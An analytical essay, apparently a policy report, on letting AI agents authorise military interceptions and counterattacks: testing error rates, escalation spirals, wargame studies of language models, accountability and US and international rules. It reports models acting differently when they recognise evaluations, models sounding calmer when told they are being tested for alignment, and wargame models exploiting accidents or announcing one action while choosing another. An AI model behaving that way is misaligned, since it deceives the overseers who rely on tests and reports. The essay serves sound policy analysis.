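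Each of those trials must also present something that the agent should not shoot, such as a friendly drone or an airliner. Shooting down 3,000 enemy drones would not test for wrongful engagements. The trials must be independent too. Testers could reach 3,000 tracks by simulating 75 swarms of forty, but if the agent tends to be right or wrong about a whole swarm at once, they have in effect run only 75 trials. That would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 25.

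Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too lenient a standard. If each coalition sortie over Iraq in 2003 had given an agent one chance to err, about 41 aircraft would have been lost at that rate, compared with the two that Patriot batteries shot down. Showing that an agent does better than the Patriot's record of about 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 trials without a mistake.

Simulation makes it practical to run that many trials on an agent. Nobody has put an officer through 3,000 realistic decisions to establish an error rate, whereas testers can run copies of an agent day and night, and the result applies to every identical copy. But the result is only as good as the simulation. Live trials at twenty a day would take five months, and testers would have to start again after a significant update to the model. Agents may also behave differently under test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI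 found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor.

The rule of three also applies only under conditions like those in the trials, which an enemy has good reason to change. Suppose an agent errs once in 10,000 ordinary tracks but once in 20 when it faces a new kind of deception. If the enemy applies that deception to just 5% of tracks, the overall error rate rises to about 1 in 385, and the agent no longer meets the standard it passed. An enemy who captures an interceptor and learns what confuses it could use that method far more often. Testers can hire people to attack the agent before an enemy does. This finds many weaknesses but cannot quantify those that remain.

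### An agent that can only check or refuse

These problems matter less if the agent does not authorise the shot. It could instead review an officer's decision and raise a warning, or be able to block a shot but not order one.

| Agent's role | What it takes to fire a wrong shot | What it takes to hold back a right one | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorises | The agent errs | The agent errs | Removes the wait for a person |
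| Warns the officer | The officer errs, and the agent misses it or the officer ignores the warning | The officer errs, or gives way to a false warning | Slightly slower |
| Can veto the officer | Both err | Either errs | Slightly slower |

A test by Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well models can spot legal violations. To validate their judges, they had five models check 27 answers that human experts had also assessed. The published percentages imply that 13 answers were lawful and 14 were not. With the experts' checklists, the models on average caught about 84% of the violations and wrongly objected to about 6% of the lawful answers. Using their own legal judgement instead, they caught about 63% and wrongly objected to 20%.

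Suppose an agent that performed as well as the models with checklists could veto an officer's decisions, and that 20 of every 1,000 shots the officer approved were wrong. The agent would stop about 17 of the 20, but would also block about 60 of the 980 good ones. The veto would be worthwhile if a wrong shot is at least three and a half times as bad as a missed attacker. Without the checklists, the agent would stop about 13 wrong shots and block 196 good ones, and a wrong shot would have to be about fifteen times as bad for the veto to be worthwhile. If the agent could only warn, the officer would take a second look at about 77 shots and could overrule the false alarms. That would be better whenever there is time. These rates come from a small sample of written plans, so they may not hold for radar tracks. No military test appears to have compared the three roles directly.

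Having two decision-makers helps only if they make different mistakes. If the agent that compiled the officer's picture of the situation also checks the officer's decision, a drone it mislabelled as hostile will look hostile both times. The checker should therefore be a different model with access to the raw sensor data. It also needs power over the weapon in cases where a warning might be ignored, because the agents that objected in DeepMind's experiment were right but their objections made no difference.

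An enemy can also achieve less by deceiving an agent that has only a veto. Fooling an authorising agent may get it to fire on friendly aircraft or civilians, but fooling a vetoing agent can only make it hold fire. For a counterattack, that is usually the safer failure, and an officer who has an hour to decide loses little by waiting for the agent's check. In a swarm attack, holding fire may be what the enemy wants, and an agent that only checks doesn't help an officer who has forty tracks to assess and time for only ten. A force that let an agent authorise interceptions for that reason could give the veto to simple software. That software would block any shot that left the defended zone, exceeded the permitted number or went towards a listed flight path, however good the agent's reasons seemed.

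## Would faster authority to strike back make escalation more likely?

A mistaken shot at a drone usually leads to nothing beyond the loss of the drone, but a mistaken counterattack gives the other side a reason to fire back. If that side has also delegated the decision to AI agents, the two sides can exchange fire many times before anyone learns that the first strike was a mistake.

### How a spiral would start

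Critics of delegated counterattack fear this sequence:

1. Sensors report an attack that is not one, or a real attack whose sender is unclear.
2. A machine finds that the conditions of its permission hold, and strikes the presumed sender.
3. The other side's machine detects that strike and answers it under its own permission.
4. Each further strike meets the conditions for the next one.
5. Leaders find the original mistake only after both countries have come under real attack.

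Only the first step contains an error. From the third step on, both machines correctly identify real attacks, so better identification makes a spiral less likely to start but does not help stop one that has started.

Suppose two countries, North and South, are in a tense dispute. Ten of South's unarmed survey drones lose satellite navigation and drift across the border towards one of North's air bases. The times below, in minutes and seconds, are illustrative.

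| Time | Both sides delegate interception only | Both sides also delegate counterattack |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The drones cross the border | The drones cross the border |
| 1:00 | North's machine shoots them down | North's machine shoots them down |
| 1:10 | Officers on both sides start asking what happened | North's machine fires rockets at the drones' control station |
| 1:50 | | South's machine detects the rockets and fires at their launchers |
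| 2:30 | | North's machine detects that salvo and fires again |
| 3:10 | | The first rockets land and kill the station's crew; South's machine fires again |
| 20:00 | South's engineers find the fault and South calls North | South's engineers find the same fault, after as many as 29 salvoes |

Interception costs South ten drones in both cases. The spiral starts at 1:10, with the order to counterattack. If *f* is the time of the first counterattack, *r* the time each side needs to answer a salvo, and *c* the time at which the two sides find and share the mistake, the number of salvoes before the correction is at most

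1 + (*c* − *f*) / *r*, rounded down.

Here that is 1 + (1,200 − 70) / 40 seconds, or 29, although either side might run out of rockets first. If people took an hour to decide on a counterattack, *f* would be later than *c*, and nobody would fire a rocket.

Either country alone can stop the chain of automatic counterattacks by leaving the decision to counterattack with its leaders. If North delegates that decision to a machine but South does not, North's machine fires one salvo, and South's leaders learn within twenty minutes that their own drones set it off. They may still choose to retaliate for the dead crew.

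Even rare false alarms could matter. If each country has twenty bases, and each base has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a false alarm that meets the conditions for striking back, the chance of at least one such alarm across both countries in ten years is about 33%.

The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, a column by Joey Gagnard, warns that when AI reacts to AI, the time for diplomacy shrinks from hours to milliseconds. Milliseconds is too short for physical weapons, since the rockets in the example take two minutes to arrive. But most rockets can't be recalled, so the useful time is the ten seconds before launch. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes the pressure to escalate from the capacity to de-escalate. It gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case in which both were high, and leaders in 1962 had days to use that capacity.

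The law on such mistakes is unsettled. North would believe in good faith that it was defending itself, which lawyers call "putative" self-defence. Amoroso and colleagues note that scholars have written little about it, mostly in connection with cyberattacks.

### The first crisis games with language models

The machines in the example only follow their permissions. An agent with more discretion might hold fire because it notices that ten survey drones would be an unusual attack, or it might go further than its commander intended. Researchers have looked for such tendencies by putting language models through simulated crises.

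Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight countries over 14 turns of one day each. In each game, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Five models each played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over a game. In some games, the researchers' escalation score rose by more than 50% in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. In the neutral games, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

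*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the neutral game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models are premature. However, even the calmer games escalated somewhat, and the result also implies that a careless or aggressive instruction could raise the score.

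*Human vs. Machine: Behavioral Differences Between Expert Humans and Language Models in Wargame Simulations* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the mechanism above. In its wargame, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan. They first set rules for a new AI weapon, then planned what to do after it misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models simulated similar teams and chose 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did.

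The models also favoured the rule "Hold fire unless fired upon" more than the experts did. That rule forbids firing first, but it would not have stopped the spiral between North and South, because each side really was under fire after 1:10.

### What accidents and deadlines did

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games totaling 329 turns between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The available actions included eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them.

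The game also included accidents, which gave nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. Only the model that had the accident was told about it, and its opponent saw just the result. Accidents happened in 86% of the games and led to two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear campaign that it called "controlled", and the accident turned it into total war. Some models tried to use their accidents to their advantage. One reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, which could be useful.

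This is the closest evidence on how models respond to a false attack, and it is discouraging. However, the accidents worsened real nuclear crises rather than starting conflicts where there were none.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the difference. The deadlines were also counted in turns, and a side that was losing when they expired had lost for good, so these results provide little evidence about how an agent would act with ten seconds to decide.

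The rules of the game probably account for some of the violence. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side with enough territory won, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. Yet when GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, so the rules did not make runaway escalation inevitable.

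### Ninety-five per cent or two per cent

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8–22% depending on the model.

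Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use. A low rate per decision is therefore not very reassuring for a machine that makes many decisions in a crisis. The opponent's moves and the scoring rules may explain much of the rest of the gap.

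The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who saw an agent hold back in one test would learn little about what it would do the next time.

Small changes in the set-up can affect a model's advice more than the facts of the crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When that power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models recommended one in most runs whatever the language. The high rates are unsurprising because the prompt presented the crisis as a game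 that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians.

The newest models say they are less willing to start a war when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. Across 12,800 answers, adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The models also gave less weight to the chance of success. An agent may therefore be less restrained in service than it seems in an announced safety test.

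People also escalate, and most of these studies had no human comparison group. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models four exercises that graduate students had played, three on international crises and one on a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students in 25–54% of first-round decisions and 16–33% of second-round ones. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round, and the models mostly justified theirs by appealing to cooperation and stability.

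### What the games cannot show about a command system

These studies are good at finding ways a model might fail, such as exploiting an accident or changing its answer between runs. But they cannot measure how often a real system would escalate, because the models decided national policy from written briefings, over turns or days. An agent at an air base would read sensor data, work within rules of engagement and have seconds to act. Engineers could also add software that blocks most of the options on Payne's menu.

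The menus of options were also narrow. Jensen and colleagues point out that their models could not ask for more information or signal privately to the other side. Both are among the most useful responses to an ambiguous attack, so the study could not show whether a model would have chosen them.

None of the games compared responses to the same false alarm with and without a pause for human review, which is the comparison needed to address the dispute over delegation. The case against delegated counterattack therefore rests more on the timing in the example than on the models' behaviour. A simple rule-based machine could start the same spiral. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no method exists to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. No such method exists for presidents either, although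 they can take an hour to think before deciding.

### How delegation could calm a crisis

Supporters of delegated defence can argue that automatic interception gives leaders more time to decide. Suppose forty drones attack a base that holds 24 rocket launchers, and each drone that gets through destroys one. If the defence stops half of the drones, the base loses 20 launchers, and its commander may want to fire the other four before the next wave. If it stops 95%, the base loses two, and the commander can wait until morning. Fewer deaths would also reduce public anger and the pressure to retaliate.

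This is a good argument. Amoroso and colleagues object that leaders may use the time gained from faster nuclear warning to check the alarm, but interception avoids this objection because it limits the damage whether or not leaders yet understand the attack. However, a good defence could make its owner more willing to attack first, because the owner has less to fear from retaliation. The argument also supports only interception, since a leader who is safe enough to wait has less need for a machine that strikes back at once.

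Deterrence is the better argument for delegating the counterattack itself. An enemy who knows that retaliation is automatic cannot hope that frightened leaders will back down. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. But deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to attack, and in the example nobody in South had decided anything. In Payne's games, opponents also de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

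Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, question whether AI must speed up war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a track is hostile, and judgement means deciding what matters and how much. AI makes prediction easier, and they expect this to increase armed forces' need for human judgement, just as cheaper bread increases demand for the butter people eat with it. They also expect enemies to attack that judgement with disinformation and morally difficult targets, which could make wars longer and less decisive.

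They allow one exception, which is that a machine can apply people's judgement many times if people can specify it in advance. They consider this safe when data are plentiful and risky when data are sparse. Intercepting small drones over empty ground fits the safe case fairly well. Deciding whether to answer an unexplained attack involves both sparse data and difficult judgement, and they think people do better in such cases. A written permission to counterattack replaces the difficult judgement with a clear rule but adds no data about who attacked, so the commander is left with a clear rule and sparse data, the combination they call risky.

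Their essay predates today's language models, which can do some of the tasks it reserves for people. Its larger weakness is that it describes what a sensible force would need, but a force that fears losing a war in minutes might delegate the decision anyway.

Limits written in advance could also restrain a frightened commander. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data under stress. A rule that staff wrote calmly months earlier might forbid any strike across a border without a second source, and software could enforce it. Deciding beforehand has this advantage even if no machine has authority to fire, because software can block a commander's counterattack without being able to order one.

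### More lawful targets, less restraint

Faster targeting could also increase destruction without any false alarm or spiral. Shereshevsky, who developed this argument with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, stresses that it is theoretical. They fear that armed forces will lose a restraint that came partly from limited capacity. In his illustration, people find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, which is 18,250 a year, or about 180 times as many.

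The legal test of proportionality applies to each attack separately. If strikes were expected to kill one civilian for every two targets, 100 strikes would kill about 50 civilians and 18,250 would kill about 9,100, even if the expected harm was not excessive in any single strike.

The reported increase in Gaza was larger. Amoroso and colleagues quote unnamed Israeli sources from the +972 and Local Call investigation, who said output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase in the number of targets generated, not the number struck.

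Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that AI helps to select. The law could presume such a strike unlawful if expected civilian harm passed a fixed threshold, or permit it only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high-value, and a defender might exploit the threshold by moving more of its forces among civilians. It is also unclear how much the software matters when the two sides hate each other deeply. They might strike as much as they could even without the software, and ammunition shortages would still limit them if they used it.

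### Putting the pause back

Several measures could interrupt the spiral between North and South. The next table applies each one to the same false alarm.

| Measure | Most salvoes before the two sides correct the mistake | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | |
| Each permission lapses after one counterattack | 2 | The machine cannot answer a second real attack |
| A hotline that corrects the mistake in 5 minutes | 6 | Both sides must staff it and believe it |
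| A 5-minute delay before any counterattack | 3 | Mobile launchers may escape |
| The hotline and the delay together | 0 | Both of the above |
| People decide on counterattacks, taking an hour | 0 | Launchers have longer to escape or fire again |

The simplest measure is to let AI agents fire interceptors but leave the decision to counterattack to people. This requires no agreement with the other side. Agents could still find the launchers and prepare a strike while people decide, so that fewer launchers escape.

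A delay rule works only if the delay is longer than the time needed to find a mistake, so five minutes is too short if engineers need twenty. A fixed delay is also hard to keep if a force expects to lose its launchers while it waits, so good interception and hardened shelters make the rule more credible.

A hotline lets one side correct a misunderstanding sooner, but the other side has to believe the explanation. South's claim that its drones had lost their way would sound the same if South were lying to gain time. The call would be more convincing if South made it before the drones crossed the border and sent flight data that North could compare with its own radar. Such a line should therefore connect air-defence headquarters as well as heads of government, and the two sides should practise using it.

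Gagnard proposes a treaty to verify safeguards that keep a human on the loop. A supervisor with ten seconds to veto a counterattack would probably not discover that another country's drones had a navigation fault, so a treaty against this risk would do better to require human approval before a counterattack. Either treaty would be hard to verify, because a force can turn off the approval requirement by changing a software setting that inspectors cannot see from outside.

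States have gone furthest in committing to human control over nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use them, and a proposed US statute would make such a rule law. But even an agent that cannot launch nuclear weapons might, if it has authority over conventional counterattacks, strike a radar that also gives warning of nuclear attack or a launcher that can carry nuclear missiles, and the other side could take this for the start of a nuclear war. Any permission to counterattack should therefore exclude those targets too, and it should exclude all launchers if the force cannot tell which are nuclear.

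## Who answers for a delegated strike, and what the rules now say

In the border incident between North and South, North's machine killed the crew of a control station because ten lost survey drones had met the conditions under which it was allowed to fire. Nobody in North intended to kill people who had attacked no one. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so South could demand compensation whether a soldier or software chose the target. It is much less certain that anyone could hold North's commander to account, and hardly any rules mention AI agents.

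### What the law requires of people who plan attacks

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, turns the principles of distinction, precaution and proportionality into duties for those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and the attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual contains similar duties.

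A commander who gives an agent advance authority is planning an attack, so these duties apply when the commander writes the permission. What counts as feasible depends partly on the equipment. A commander who lists a launch site and cannot check it again may have done enough by checking it once. If the agent has a working camera, another check just before the strike is feasible, and a permission that did not require one would be hard to defend. Better agents could therefore raise the legal standard for the commanders who use them.

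The duty to stop an attack is hard to apply when authority to fire is given in advance, because the treaty does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty binds only people who have the authority and practical ability to cancel the attack. If jamming cuts the agent off, nobody can cancel it. The agent may detect civilians at the site, but the law places no duties on software. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while a permission to fire may last for days. A commander who picks a method that nobody can call off should therefore have to set tighter conditions at the start, including an order to hold fire if the sensors detect civilians.

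### The responsibility gap

A court can punish a person only if it finds them at fault. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who made an honest mistake had neither. Command responsibility also makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew of them, or in some courts should have known, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But it requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one. Prosecutors would have to treat the agent as a weapon and ask what the commander knew when switching it on.

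Responsibility is also in doubt for weapons much simpler than an agent. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether an officer who approved a tank formation as a swarm's target would be responsible if the tanks scattered and the swarm then broke the law.

Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*:

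1. Armed forces fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for each wrongful death.
2. The developers cannot fairly answer for it if they warned that the machine might choose wrongly.
3. The commander cannot if the machine chose a target that the commander's orders did not determine.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.
5. Therefore nobody can, and it is wrong to use such machines.

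The usual reply is that commanders already answer for acts they delegate. A captain who sends out a patrol is responsible for its orders, training and supervision, even though the captain does not pick its targets. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that the commanders and officials who limit the use of autonomous weapons can share responsibility for them in the same way.

This reply refutes the third step in many cases. Suppose tests show that an agent fires one wrong shot in 1,000, and the commander expects it to fire 500 times during a campaign. The chance of at least one wrong shot is about 39%. The commander cannot know which shot will be wrong, but can foresee that one may well be and can answer for accepting that risk.

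The comparison with a patrol also helps Sparrow, however. If a sergeant murders a prisoner without warning, the captain may be blameless, but the sergeant still goes to prison. When an agent does something that its commander could not have foreseen, there is no sergeant. How often that would happen depends on what went wrong:

| Cause of the wrong strike | Who could have prevented it | How they might answer for it |
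|---|---|---|
| The commander let the agent fire in fog, where nobody had tested it | The commander | Military discipline, or prosecution if the commander knew of the danger to civilians |
| Officials cleared the agent after too few trials | Those officials | Discipline or dismissal |
| The manufacturer hid a known fault | The manufacturer | Civil claims, or prosecution for fraud |
| The agent misread an order in a way that careful testing had not revealed | Nobody, given what they knew | The state pays compensation, and engineers correct every copy |

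A true gap in responsibility arises only when the agent misreads an order. That risk is small for an interceptor allowed to fire only at small drones over its own base, because it has few ways to surprise a careful commander. It is larger for an agent that interprets a commander's intent and is allowed to strike back.

Human approval does not guarantee that an individual will answer for a death either. Nobody was tried for killing the 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655, although people made every decision that led to the shot. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime. This would compensate families and give states a financial reason to test carefully, but it would not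 satisfy anyone who, like Sparrow, wants a person to answer for the death.

Blaming the nearest officer would be a worse solution. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A supervisor with ten seconds to veto a strike could easily become one.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Pentagon has not defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

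The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard concerns broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which could then operate by itself. On that reading, the directive allows a person to authorize fire in advance.

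The Pentagon describes its own rule more strictly than the directive is written. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", although the directive does not contain that phrase. The official added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. This rules out blaming the software but does not settle which person is responsible.

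Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, describe the weapon, and explain why the waiver was granted and how long it is expected to last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act does not require another notice if the waiver runs longer than expected.

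Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the senior reviews if they fire only at objects and defend a crewed base, vehicle or ship against a time-critical or saturation attack. They must still allow appropriate human judgement. At the air base, the exemption would cover a machine that shot at the thirty drones under an officer's supervision, but not the same machine acting on advance authority with nobody watching, or one that struck the launch site.

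### "Any lawful use" and the order to rewrite the directive

The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces the Senate's current unease to a series of such policy changes. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Basumallik and colleagues quote his strategy memo of the same date: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

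Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts and began removing its tools.

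Defenders of the Pentagon can argue that elected governments should decide how a country fights, and that a commander cannot rely on software whose supplier may forbid a use during a war. The company's defenders can reply that the maker of a model knows where it is unreliable, and that other manufacturers also refuse to certify their products for unsafe uses.

Neither position would restrain agents much. A contract binds one supplier, and the Pentagon can buy from another. "Any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and a use that breaks the directive may still be lawful. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons also did not cover software that helps people choose targets. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped US forces organise the first day's strikes on Iran during the dispute.

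Doctrine has also moved towards more delegation. Bloomberg reported in June that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the action is firing, that describes a human on the loop, but it could also be something harmless, such as pointing a camera. Doctrine guides how commanders plan and fight but does not override the directive's reviews.

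In a memorandum on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memorandum's aim of adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording could become a useful limit on agents if the new directive explains how it applies to software that issues orders. No new version appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or not published the new text, though the 2024 defence act requires it to brief Congress within 30 days of any change.

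Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update for the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the rewrite because he trusts the military to put reliability first. He would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

### What Congress may require

Both chambers addressed the subject in their drafts of the 2027 defence authorisation act. The House passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate's armed services committee approved a separate bill in June, but LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no Senate action after a 27 July motion to take it up. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that each chamber released a version that day, so the bill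 was not yet law. The provisions below come from the earlier drafts, which the negotiators could change.

The House bill is broad but leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon. The official summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes new rules for autonomous weapons and for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says these systems include software for planning operations, developing targets and recommending engagements. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The Pentagon would have a year to comply. Basumallik and colleagues note that its new policy would also need procedures to identify the commanders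 or operators who authorise, supervise and terminate a use of force.

The Senate committee's text is more specific. According to Liang, operators must be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would matter in any inquiry. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly had proposed similar rules in his own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that he added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the defence bill. The text would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose its target.

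The committee also wants more AI agents. Its draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has one section on using them "at scale and speed" and another on their security standards.

Much of the Senate text follows a bill by the senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would require personnel to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons, which would rule out advance authority for any weapon that might lose its link. Two of its exceptions bear directly on the dispute over delegation:

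- **Supervised defence.** Weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks would escape the senior reviews, as many do now, and also the bill's general duties on human judgement, monitoring and accuracy. A separate ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgement would still apply to them.
- **Weapons that nobody continuously monitors.** The defence secretary could exempt one after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could object within 30 days.

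The second exception is a sensible test for advance authority, because it requires a comparison with a supervised machine doing the same job. But a committee's objection might not hold up in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law. The comparison would need good testing, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds from the office that would have to ensure these systems work in realistic conditions.

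The Coons–Reed bill deals poorly with agents. It covers any "artificial intelligence capability" but exempts "systems that are not weapon systems", so lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers an agent in the command software. The bill puts a weapon in its higher risk level if the weapon's failure could endanger people, but it puts an AI capability there if the capability uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect its mission. An agent that authorised strikes could therefore stay in the lower level however many civilians its mistakes might kill. The higher level would add little protection anyway, because the only extra step it requires is a privacy assessment.

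Each approval would last three years and would also cover substantially similar versions, although developers release new models many times a year. The bill calls for more testing after changes to a system, but it is unclear how much an agent could change before its approval no longer applied. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them.

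Both chambers' drafts would also make the Pentagon record AI failures, and the Senate's would include near misses. These records would help researchers who now learn mostly from disasters.

### Britain, NATO, China and the UN talks

Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, not just in weapons. Each major part of the organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as vague as the American standard.

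In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles apply to military AI in general, so they cover an agent in a command system. Governability includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which nobody could do with an agent that had lost contact. But the principles set no tests or penalties, and each member applies them to its own forces.

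China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit very little. Its 2022 paper for the UN expert group proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper appears to mean that a weapon must have all five to be banned. If so, a weapon with the other four features would be allowed as long as people could stop it.

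In September 2025, 42 states told the same UN group that its draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But the group works by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest. The review conference of November 2026 did not agree to start negotiations, so no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force or under negotiation in that forum. States that want one could negotiate it elsewhere, as was done for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the main military powers could then stay out.

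The group's drafts could still help national lawmakers. They describe an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can select and engage a target without human intervention. That wording could cover an agent and a battery together, though neither would meet it alone.

### An agent that gives the order

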